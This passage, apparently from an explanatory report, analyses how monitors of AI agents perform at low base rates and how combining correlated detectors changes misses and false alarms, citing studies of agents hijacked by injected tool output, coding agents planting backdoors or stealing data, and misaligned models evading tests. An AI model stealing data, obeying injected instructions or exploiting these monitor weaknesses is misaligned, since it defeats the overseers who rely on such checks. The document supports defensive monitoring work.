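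Testing fewer people can raise the base rate. The US Energy Department later reduced its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Suppose all ten imaginary spies worked among 2,500 people in the most sensitive jobs. The more sensitive threshold would still catch eight of them, and only about 400 loyal employees would fail. The share of spies among those who fail would rise from 0.5% to 2%.

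Any spy outside the 2,500 would go untested. An operator could similarly concentrate review on agents with access to credentials or live databases, but this works only if the misbehaviour that matters happens there.

### What tests of agent monitors leave out

Tests of agent monitors usually contain far more misbehaviour than an operator would expect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for misbehaviour in records of agents' actions. In test sets that contained both normal behaviour and misbehaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

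Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions in which some agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. One detector, a logistic regression, classified sessions using the tools the agent called and features such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77% and flagged 19% of innocent sessions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

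On a test set in which half the sessions were attacks, 80% of the detector's alarms would be correct. When 2% of sessions are attacks, it flags about 200 of every 1,000 sessions. Only 7.6% of those alarms are correct, which is 12 false alarms for every correct one. When 0.1% of sessions are attacks, 0.4% of alarms are correct.

A small neural network that read the tool calls in order caught 68% of attacks, fewer than the logistic regression, but flagged only 4.5% of innocent sessions. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 15, and at the 2% attack rate its precision was 24%, three times that of the logistic regression. An operator who compared only detection rates would have wrongly chosen the logistic regression.

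Precision also depended on which innocent sessions were in the test. AgentDrift includes both ordinary innocent sessions and "hard negatives", which are deliberately difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The 7.6% precision comes from a test in which 27% of innocent sessions were hard negatives, and nobody knows what the share would be in a real deployment. An operator who measured the false-alarm rate on easy cases could therefore badly underestimate the workload, even if they knew the base rate exactly.

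A detector can raise no false alarms on one benchmark and still fail on another. A classifier that read the full text of each session caught 76% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 825 innocent sessions, but it had mostly learned how the benchmark's makers had generated the data. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary innocent training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the classifier on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Gao also used, its AUROC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

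Even taken at face value, 825 sessions without a false alarm are too few to establish high precision. Abbasi and colleagues calculate a lower limit of 77% for this classifier's precision at an attack rate of 2%. At an attack rate of 1 in 10,000, the same evidence gives a lower limit of only about 1.6%.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was less affected by the change of benchmark. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and uses the model to check whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Running on an open Llama model, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its standard decision rule flagged 17% of innocent sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6%. Switching the underlying model to Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut false alarms to 3.8% and raised precision to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, AlignmentCheck with Sonnet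 5.5 flagged 31% of innocent sessions, and precision fell to 5.4%.

### Recalculating precision at lower base rates

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on coding agents whose misbehaviour ranged from data theft to hidden backdoors. Their best all-round monitor, which used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step, caught 95.4% of the bad sessions and flagged 5.6% of the innocent ones. They calculated that if 8.1% of sessions were bad, 60% of the flagged sessions would be bad (the monitor's precision).

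The paper describes 8.1% as realistic, and even conservative, because agents failed more often in other studies, including AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Failure rates under such tests are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

The likelihood ratios from the study make it easy to recalculate precision at lower base rates. The table also shows a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini and a guardrail that searches for matches to 847 fixed patterns:

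| Base rate | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini | 847 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The pattern-matching guardrail flagged 86% of bad sessions, but it also flagged 78% of benign ones. Its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a flagged session is hardly more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

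The o4-mini column rests on very little data, although it looks best. Felicia and colleagues measured these false-alarm rates on 108 innocent sessions, and o4-mini's rate of 0.9% comes from a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.02% to 5%, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 27%.

Results for the GPT-4.1-mini monitor also changed sharply on a larger set of matched sessions, where it caught 62% of the bad ones and flagged 36% of the innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio there was 1.7, compared with 17 on the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues attribute the higher false-alarm rate to innocent sessions that were artificially hard for this monitor, and regard the smaller set as the fairer test. The difference between the two sets still supports Abbasi and colleagues' warning that a precision figure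 means little without a description of the innocent cases used to measure it.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task. The monitor sees only the early steps of a plan, each defensible by itself, and must predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. In one example, an academic adjusts admissions criteria step by step to favour chosen applicants. The study calculates precision using an assumed base rate of 8%, taken from estimates of the share of user requests that are malicious. The paper describes this figure as only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave.

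The study calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%, but it missed 31% of bad cases.

If only 1 in 10,000 plans involved misbehaviour, Gemma's precision would fall to 0.06%. GPT-5.4's precision would stay perfect only if its true false-alarm rate were exactly zero. Even if all 1,000 plans in the benchmark had been innocent and GPT-5.4 had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would reduce its precision to about 2% at the same base rate.

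### Does a low base rate make monitoring pointless?

A monitor is tempting to switch off when 99% of its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

The alternative to reviewing alarms is to review sessions at random or not at all. In the million sessions with 100 bad ones, a person who reads the example monitor's 10,089 alarms can find 90 bad sessions in 1,680 hours. Reading the same number of sessions at random would find about one. Finding 90 at random would require reading about 900,000 sessions, which takes 150,000 hours. The monitor therefore makes the search about 90 times as efficient, despite its low precision.

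Each catch takes about 112 reviews, or about 19 hours of a reviewer's time, so the search is worthwhile if the damage it prevents outweighs that time. That seems likely for a stolen credential or a deleted database, and unlikely for a badly formatted file. Running the monitor adds little expense. Felicia and colleagues put the cost of their GPT-4.1-mini monitor at $0.0003 per step, which comes to less than $4,000 for a million sessions of the length in their test.

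The objection is stronger when an alarm triggers a harmful response. If the operator blocked every session that the example monitor flagged, 111 innocent users would lose their work for every bad session stopped. Wilde, in *Decision Theory in Practice*, warns that mass screening for rare problems, such as with polygraphs or by scanning private messages, can do more harm than good. The cost-weighted threshold leads to the same conclusion, because if blocking requires a likelihood ratio of 500, a session that barely crosses the threshold for review shouldn't be blocked.

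It is also easy to read too much into the absence of an alarm. In the example, a session that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being bad, but the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before monitoring, and the monitor still missed ten bad sessions. The National Research Council's committee feared that overconfidence in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

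The committee advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee. Medicine often handles imperfect screening tests this way, but doctors usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and the committee knew of none for the polygraph. An AI operator can at least have a person read the flagged session. But fewer than 1% of the sessions sent for review are bad, so a reviewer who recognised 90% of the bad ones and wrongly condemned 1% of the innocent ones would still be wrong in more than half of their guilty verdicts.

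The committee also considered using the polygraph in sequence with other screening techniques. It saw good theoretical reasons to expect this to improve detection, but found no serious investigation of the idea.

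## How independent evidence moves the trade-off

The theoretical case for combining evidence sources rests on three premises:

1. A monitor can't do better than the best ROC curve for the evidence it reads.
2. A second evidence source carries information about whether a session is bad that the first source lacks.
3. The rule for combining the two sources uses that information.

If all three are true, a monitor that reads both sources can miss fewer bad sessions and also raise fewer false alarms.

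The first premise follows mathematically from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The limit applies to each body of evidence separately, so two sources together can have a better curve than either has alone. The second premise is empirical, so an operator has to check it for each pair of sources, using sessions that people have already labelled as bad or innocent. The third is partly mathematical, because the lemma guarantees that some rule makes full use of both sources, but the operator still has to check whether their own rule comes close. Xu's monitors, for example, made poor use of a second run until the prompt included an explanation of how to compare it.

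The new information must also change which sessions score above the operator's threshold. If the second source only helps to rank sessions that the first monitor scores as clearly innocent, and never lifts one of them above the threshold, the operator catches the same sessions as before.

### Conditional independence

The gain is easiest to calculate when the two sources are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether a session is bad or innocent, the result from one source tells us nothing more about the result from the other. If x is the record from the first source and y is the record from the second, then:

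in bad sessions, P₁(x and y) = P₁(x) × P₁(y)

in innocent sessions, P₀(x and y) = P₀(x) × P₀(y)

Conditionally independent monitors can flag the same sessions far more often than they would by chance. Suppose 1% of sessions are bad, and two such monitors read different evidence, each with the example monitor's 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. Each monitor flags 1.9% of all sessions, but the second flags 43% of the sessions that the first one flags, because nearly half of those sessions are bad.

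Conditional independence only rules out agreement beyond what the monitors' separate flag rates for innocent and bad sessions would produce. The second monitor must flag 1% of innocent sessions and 90% of bad ones, whether or not the first monitor flagged them. Real sources often break this condition because the same odd but innocent session triggers false alarms in both, so the results below are closer to a best case than a forecast.

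### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Dividing the equation for bad sessions by the one for innocent sessions gives a simple result:

likelihood ratio of x and y together = likelihood ratio of x × likelihood ratio of y

For the two example monitors, the possible results are:

| Result | Innocent sessions | Bad sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the session | 0.01% | 81% | 8,100 |
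| Exactly one flags it | 1.98% | 18% | 9.1 |
| Neither flags it | 98.01% | 1% | 0.01 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the example monitor raises about 111 false alarms for every correct one. Requiring a second, independent monitor of the same quality to raise an alarm too cuts that ratio by a factor of 90, so about 45% of double alarms are correct.

It is also evidence when one of these monitors raises no alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 99%, or about 0.1. If one monitor raises an alarm and the other doesn't, the combined likelihood ratio is therefore about 9, compared with 90 for the alarm alone.

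Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and most of the theory uses logarithms because sums are easier to handle. In base 10, an alarm from either monitor adds 1.95 and a silence subtracts 1. Two alarms add up to 3.91. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a session with a total of 3 has an even chance of being bad.

### Adding the squared d′ values

The same rule works for graded scores. In the equal-variance normal model, let x be a session's score, measured in standard deviations above the innocent average. The likelihood ratio is the height of the bad-session curve at x divided by the height of the innocent curve, and its natural logarithm is:

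log likelihood ratio = d′x − d′²/2

For two independent sources with sensitivities d₁ and d₂, the logarithms add. The part of the total that depends on the session is d₁x₁ + d₂x₂, a weighted sum of the two scores. It averages 0 in innocent sessions and d₁² + d₂² in bad ones. Because the variances of independent scores also add, its variance is d₁² + d₂² in both cases. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives:

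combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Two monitors with a d′ of 3.61 therefore have a combined d′ of 5.10. The table shows what that does to misses, and what happens if the second source is weaker:

| d′ of the second source | Combined d′ | Misses at 1% false alarms | Misses at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 3.61 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 3.74 | 8% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.13 | 4% | 15% |
| 3.61 | 5.10 | 0.3% | 2% |

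In the bottom row, if the operator allows 0.1% false alarms, the false alarm rate falls from the single monitor's 1% to 0.1%, and the miss rate falls from 10% to about 2%. The operator can reduce misses further, to 0.3%, only by leaving false alarms at 1%.

A weak second source adds little, because its d′ is squared before it is added. A source with a d′ of 1 contributes 1 to a total that is already 13. Even equally good sources bring diminishing returns. The combined d′ of n such sources grows as the square root of n, so it takes four sources to double the d′ of one and nine to triple it.

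Psychologists have used the square-root rule since the 1960s, and David Green and John Swets derive it in chapter 9 of their 1966 textbook on signal detection. *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, by Swets, Shipley and colleagues, describes an experiment in which listeners tried to detect a tone in noise over several observations. When the noise was different each time, detectability grew as the square root of the number of observations. In another condition, the noise was the same each time, so only errors that arose inside the listener could average out. From this the researchers estimated that the listener's internal noise was about as large as the noise in the headphones. Similarly, when an operator runs one monitor five times on the same session record, the noise in the record is the same each time, and only the monitor's own random errors can average out.

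### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

Some monitors return only an alarm or silence. An operator with two such monitors can require alarms from both before acting, or act on an alarm from either. If the monitors are conditionally independent, the "both" rule's detection rate is the product of their detection rates, and its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates. Under the "either" rule, the miss rates for bad sessions multiply, as do the rates of correct silence for innocent ones. Craig and Colquhoun describe the "either" rule as perhaps the simplest theory of how people detect a signal that they can both see and hear.

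For the two example monitors, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |
| Either may raise an alarm | 99% | 1.99% | 5% |

In a million sessions, 1,000 of them bad, the "both" rule produces 810 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The "either" rule catches 180 more bad sessions but raises nearly 20,000 false alarms. The better choice depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Blocking a user's work requires something like the "both" rule, while the "either" rule may be good enough for deciding which sessions to log in detail.

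There is some reason to doubt the 0.01% false-alarm rate. Certifying it directly would take about 30,000 innocent sessions. An operator could instead certify a 1% rate for each monitor with 299 sessions and multiply the two rates, but this assumes that the monitors' false alarms are independent. 299 sessions are far too few to show whether double false alarms are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

Neither rule gives the result that the three premises seemed to imply. The "both" rule cuts false alarms a hundredfold but nearly doubles the misses, while the "either" rule cuts misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable with two equally good yes/no detectors at fixed thresholds. To keep false alarms at exactly 1%, the operator must flag every session with two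 alarms and a random half of those with one. That rule catches 90% of bad sessions, the same as one monitor alone.

With a third monitor, it is possible to improve on a single monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate at the same time, as Thomopoulos and colleagues also prove. If three independent monitors like the one in the example are used, and a session is flagged when at least two of them flag it, the detection rate is 97% and the false-alarm rate is 0.03%.

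### Why graded scores do better

Two monitors are enough if the operator can see their scores. Suppose both give a session a score of 2.2, just below the threshold of 2.33. If they report only yes/no verdicts, neither flags the session, and the combined likelihood ratio is 0.01, which is strong evidence of innocence. The scores themselves have a likelihood ratio of about 4 each, or 17 together, which is evidence of misbehaviour. The results differ because a yes/no verdict treats a score just below the threshold the same as one far below it.

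The next table compares ways of combining the two example monitors when the operator allows 1% false alarms overall:

| Rule | Share of bad sessions missed |
|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% |
| Two alarms at the original thresholds | 10% |
| Either alarm, with each monitor set to 0.5% false alarms | 2.3% |
| Both alarms, with each monitor set to 10% false alarms | 2.0% |
| Sum of the two scores | 0.3% |

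Most of the improvement comes from resetting the thresholds to suit the combination, which cuts the miss rate from 10% to about 2% even when the monitors give only yes/no outputs. Adding the scores removes most of the remaining misses.

Thomopoulos and colleagues worked through an example with four detectors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. When the detectors sent only their verdicts, the best combination reported had a detection rate of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. When each detector also sent one bit showing whether its score was close to the threshold, the detection rate rose to 99.98% and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.13%. Sending full scores gave the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. So a monitor that can't produce a trustworthy score may still be nearly as useful as one that can, if it can separate confident verdicts from doubtful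 ones.

People also seem to lose information when they think in yes/no terms. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (1967), Swets and Birdsall trained three listeners to say yes or no to a tone and another three to rate its likelihood on a four-point scale. Each trial then had six intervals of noise, with the tone present in all of them or none. The yes/no group's average d′ rose from 1.19 after one interval to 2.34 after six, well short of the 2.91 that the square-root rule predicts. The rating group's average rose from 1.07 to 2.92, above the predicted 2.62.

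The rating group's result is better than the theory allows for independent, equally informative intervals, so the starting value of 1.07 was probably too low. Each group had only three people, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable, but Swets and Birdsall report that the difference between the groups appeared again when they repeated the experiment.

A score of 7 out of 10 from one language model may be stronger evidence than a 9 from another, so adding the raw scores could work less well than using one monitor alone. The operator has to convert the scores to log likelihood ratios before adding them. This requires labelled sessions, and sessions with misbehaviour are usually scarce.

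### The theory of fusing decisions

Engineers worked out much of this theory for networks of sensors. A sensor may send only a verdict, rather than everything it measures, to a central unit that combines the verdicts. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) gives limited transmission power and bandwidth as the reason engineers prefer this arrangement. An AI monitor's score takes up only a few bytes, so operators would need some other reason to discard it and keep only the verdict.

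Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, found the best way to combine verdicts from a given set of detectors. Their rule applies when the detectors are conditionally independent but not necessarily equally good. As it appears in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the central unit adds up one number for each detector:

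- for an alarm, log(detection rate/false-alarm rate)
- for a silence, log(miss rate/(1 − false-alarm rate))

It raises the final alarm if the total exceeds the logarithm of a threshold likelihood ratio. An operator who wants to minimise average loss sets that threshold using the base rate and the relative losses from the two errors, just as for a single monitor.

Suppose the example monitor works alongside a weaker one, with 70% detection and 5% false alarms. An alarm from the weaker monitor has a likelihood ratio of 14. The four possible results are:

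| Example monitor | Weaker monitor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 1,260 |
| Alarm | Silence | 28 |
| Silence | Alarm | 1.4 |
| Silence | Silence | 0.03 |

The example monitor's lone alarm is 20 times as strong as the weaker monitor's, but a simple count would treat the two middle rows as equal because each has one vote. A lone alarm from the weaker monitor provides almost no evidence, because the better monitor's lack of an alarm nearly cancels it. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) points out that the rule gives larger weights to more reliable detectors.

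To set the weights, the operator needs each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are often unknown in practice and proposes estimating them by counting, using the combined verdict of all the other detectors in place of known correct answers. If the other detectors all miss the same kind of misbehaviour, a detector that catches it will look unreliable and be given less weight.

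Chair and Varshney's rule also requires conditional independence. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to correlated verdicts, but the correlations must be known.

*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) drops the independence assumption. Its method treats each pattern of verdicts as a single observation. Two monitors can produce four patterns, and n monitors can produce 2ⁿ. The operator counts how often each pattern occurs in bad and in innocent sessions, calculates its likelihood ratio, and flags patterns starting with the highest ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule based on the same verdicts has a better ROC curve.

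They also prove that the "both" and "either" rules always lie on this best curve if the monitors are conditionally independent and each is better than chance. Without independence, both rules can be poor. In one example, the second classifier is slightly better than chance, with 42.5% detection and 40% false alarms. An alarm from the first classifier has a likelihood ratio of 3.75 when the second is silent but only 3.25 when the second also raises one, so requiring both alarms selects the weaker evidence. In another example, silence from both classifiers is twice as probable for a bad case as for an innocent one.

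On four public datasets, Barreno and colleagues combined five standard classifiers, and the combination outperformed each of them on the test data. The method's drawback is the number of estimates it needs. Five monitors require ten rates if they are assumed to be conditionally independent. Without that assumption, the operator must estimate 62 probabilities, half of them from bad sessions. Computing time also grows steeply with the number of classifiers. Combining 20 took under a minute, but Barreno and colleagues estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half.

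All these methods combine verdicts or scores from separate monitors. The alternative is to give one monitor all the evidence. If the sources are conditionally independent, this gains nothing over adding well-calibrated scores, because the combined likelihood ratio is the product of each source's ratio. But sources can also contradict each other. An agent's report that it deleted only temporary files looks harmless, and so does a log entry in which it deletes a folder called "archive". Two separate monitors would each return a low score, but a monitor that reads both can detect the mismatch.

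### Cascades

Running two monitors on every session can be expensive, especially if the second is a large language model or a person. In a cascade, the first monitor reads every session and the second reads only those the first passes on. If the final alarm requires both monitors to flag a session, the cascade makes exactly the same decisions as the "both" rule at lower cost. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the example monitor passes on about 11,000 of a million sessions, so the second monitor reads about 99% fewer sessions.

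The drawback is that a bad session the first monitor misses goes undetected, even if the second would easily have caught it. Each further stage misses more bad sessions. Three independent stages that each detect 90% of bad sessions together detect 73%.

The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. If the example monitor sends 10% of innocent sessions to the second monitor, it also sends 99% of bad ones. The second monitor can then decide using the sum of both scores, with the same threshold it would use if it read every session. The cascade misses at most the 1% of bad sessions lost at the first stage plus the 0.3% that the sum would miss anyway, and its false-alarm rate is no higher than 1%. If the second monitor costs ten times as much to run as the first, running both on every session costs 11 units per session, while the cascade costs about 2.

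A cascade misses fewer bad sessions if it keeps using the first score after the initial sorting. With both monitors set to a 10% false-alarm rate and only their verdicts counted, it misses 2% of bad sessions, compared with at most 1.3% when the first score is kept.

Under the "either" rule, a cascade barely reduces the second monitor's workload, because that monitor would still have to read every session the first did not flag, which is nearly all of them.

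Stopping early can also save effort when there are many sources to consult. The operator adds up the log likelihood ratios one source at a time and stops as soon as the total is clearly high or low. Swets and Birdsall cite a rule of thumb, derived from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, that this takes about half as many observations as fixing the number in advance. Their own listeners came fairly close to that saving. When the rating group could stop whenever they liked, they reached a d′ of 2.78 after an average of 3.2 intervals. They had needed between five and six to do as well when the number was fixed.

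The tone was present in half of those trials. Swets and Birdsall expected a variable number of observations to have an even larger advantage over a fixed number when the signal is very rare or very common, which is encouraging for operators whose sessions are nearly all innocent.

### Several decent detectors instead of one excellent one

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good detector. The square-root rule supports this. A detector with a d′ of 2.5 catches 57% of bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. If four such detectors are conditionally independent and their scores are added, they have a combined d′ of 5 and catch 99.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

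MacDermott wrote about tests for whole models, not single sessions. A developer trains a series of candidate models, tests each for misalignment (goals that differ from what the developer intended), and throws away those that fail. In his main example, 10% of candidates are aligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. By the multiplication rule, passing a second independent test of the same quality would raise that chance to 90%.

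His caveat was about the base rate. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has a 2% chance of being aligned. Each further independent test of that quality doubles the odds, so it takes seven in total to get above 50%. That is more than "a few", and it's hard to think of seven tests for misalignment that would be independent.

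Passing all seven would also be rare. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, fewer than half of the aligned models would pass all seven, and the developer would have to train about 118 candidates to find one that passed. If the developer's training methods tend to succeed or fail together, those 118 candidates might include no aligned models.

The calculation also no longer holds if the developer trains a model to pass the tests instead of using them only to reject finished models. MacDermott expects such training to mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, so a model that passes would be no more likely to be aligned than any other. Adding more tests wouldn't help much if the developer trained against all of them.

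## When the sources share their mistakes

Requiring two alarms instead of one cut false alarms a hundredfold, but only under the assumption that the monitors were conditionally independent. If the monitors tend to raise false alarms on the same cases, an operator who multiplies their likelihood ratios will be too confident that a case flagged by both is misbehaviour.

Operators rarely have direct evidence that two monitors are conditionally independent. They are more likely to know that the monitors come from different companies, read different inputs, or produce scores with a low correlation over all sessions, but none of these facts is enough to establish conditional independence.

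Monitors that two companies build separately can still react to the same features of a session. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who each take a weighted average of the same cues. Suppose a session record has two suspicious features, deletions and outside connections, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated among innocent sessions. One monitor gives deletions two-thirds of the weight and connections one-third, while the other does the reverse. By Broomell and Budescu's formula, the monitors' scores on innocent sessions have a correlation of 0.8. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.93. Random noise in each monitor would lower both figures.

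Monitors that read different inputs can also make the same mistake. When a user asks an agent to test a company's network for weaknesses, the agent's commands look like an attack, and its written reasoning is about how to break in. A monitor that reads only the commands and one that reads only the reasoning might both raise a false alarm.

The correlation over all sessions is misleading because it depends on the base rate. If two conditionally independent monitors each have the example monitor's d′ of 3.61, their scores have a correlation of 0.76 in a test where half the sessions are bad, only because both monitors score bad sessions higher. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the correlation is 0.01. It would barely change if both monitors missed exactly the same bad sessions, because there are so few. The operator therefore needs to measure the correlation separately among innocent sessions and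 among bad ones.

### Adding correlated scores

Suppose two equally good monitors have the same correlation r in both groups, and the equal-variance normal model holds. Adding their scores doubles the distance between the bad and innocent averages, to 2d′. The standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2r), because the shared noise adds up instead of partly cancelling. Dividing the first by the second gives:

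combined d′ = d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

For two copies of the example monitor, at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Correlation r | Combined d′ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.10 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.17 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 3.70 | 92% |
| 1 | 3.61 | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor is still well worth having because it cuts misses from 10% to about 3%. But an operator who assumed independence would expect 0.3% and underestimate the number of missed bad sessions by a factor of about 12.

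Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If every pair among n sources has the correlation r, then:

effective number of sources = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The combined d′ is the d′ of one source multiplied by the square root of this number.

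| Number of sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of sources is worth at most two independent ones. In general, the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation, because the noise in each score has a shared part and a private part. Averaging over many sources removes the private part but leaves the shared part, which has a variance of r. Clemen and Winkler called their upper bounds "remarkably low".

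People who rely on the same information have the same problem. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages it would sell, each using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the 13 people equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure may be slightly too low, because people's forecasts also agree when they are right.

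### Shared false alarms and shared misses

The formula for scores assumes that the monitors' scores are equally correlated in innocent and bad sessions. Real monitors might share many false alarms and few misses, or the reverse, and the consequences depend on how the operator combines the alarms.

When both monitors must raise an alarm and their false alarms are independent, the rule flags 0.01% of innocent sessions. If 20% of one monitor's false alarms also trigger the other, it flags 0.2%, 20 times as many. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million sessions still produce 810 correct double alarms, but false ones rise from about 100 to about 2,000, so precision falls from 89% to about 29%.

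Even a weak correlation can make rare events coincide many times more often than they would if they were independent. In this example, the correlation between the two monitors' false alarms is only 0.19, which would be low in many fields.

Shared misses have the opposite effect on this rule. If half of one monitor's misses are also misses for the other, both monitors catch 85% of bad sessions instead of 81%, because the failures fall on fewer sessions. The rule that accepts either alarm suffers from shared misses and benefits slightly from shared false alarms:

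| Rule | Errors independent | 20% of false alarms shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must raise an alarm: false-alarm rate | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Both must raise an alarm: detection rate | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| Either may raise an alarm: false-alarm rate | 1.99% | 1.8% | 1.99% |
| Either may raise an alarm: detection rate | 99% | 99% | 95% |

An operator who blocks a session only when both monitors flag it should worry most about shared false alarms, and one who logs every session that either monitor flags, about shared misses. A single correlation for all errors would not show which kind the monitors share.

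Disproving independence takes much less data than confirming it. On 3,000 innocent sessions, the example monitor raises about 30 false alarms. If the second monitor repeats 20% of them, the operator will see about six double alarms, while independence predicts 0.3. If the operator sees none, the true share of repeated false alarms could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, and the precision of a double alarm could be 46% instead of the 89% expected under independence. The same check for misses needs about 300 bad sessions to produce 30 misses, and few operators have that many.

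Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also concluded that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to justify it either.

### A source that is useless alone

Correlation can also help. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2, but its score rises with session length because long sessions contain more odd-looking commands. Bad and innocent sessions are equally long on average, so length alone can't separate them (its d′ is 0). An operator who tested each source separately would therefore discard length.

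Now suppose length has a correlation of 0.8 with the monitor's score, among both innocent and bad sessions. The operator can subtract 0.8 times the length, measured in standard deviations from its average, from each score. The gap between the two groups' average scores stays at 2, because average length is the same in both groups. But the subtraction removes 64% of the variance within each group, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. The combined d′ is 2/0.6, or 3.33. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection rises from 37% to 84%.

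The general formula for two sources is:

combined d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂)/(1 − r²)

The right-hand side is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two averages are while allowing for correlated noise. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses this distance to give an intuition for Clemen and Winkler's result.

The formula also implies that a decent source adds nothing when r equals the weaker source's d′ divided by the stronger one's. A source with a d′ of 2 cut the example monitor's misses from 10% to 4% when the two were independent, but it doesn't help at all if their correlation is 0.55. Above 0.55 it helps again, but only if the operator subtracts its score from the first instead of adding it.

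Strongly correlated sources are risky to combine because the weights depend on a correlation that may change. If session length stopped correlating with the monitor's score but the operator kept subtracting it, the subtraction would add noise, and d′ would fall to 1.56, below the monitor's 2 on its own.

The correlation between two sources can itself be evidence if it differs between bad and innocent sessions. For example, if an agent's report of its deletions almost always matches its log in innocent sessions but often doesn't in bad ones, a mismatch has a high likelihood ratio, even if neither source is useful alone.

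### Why separately built systems fail together

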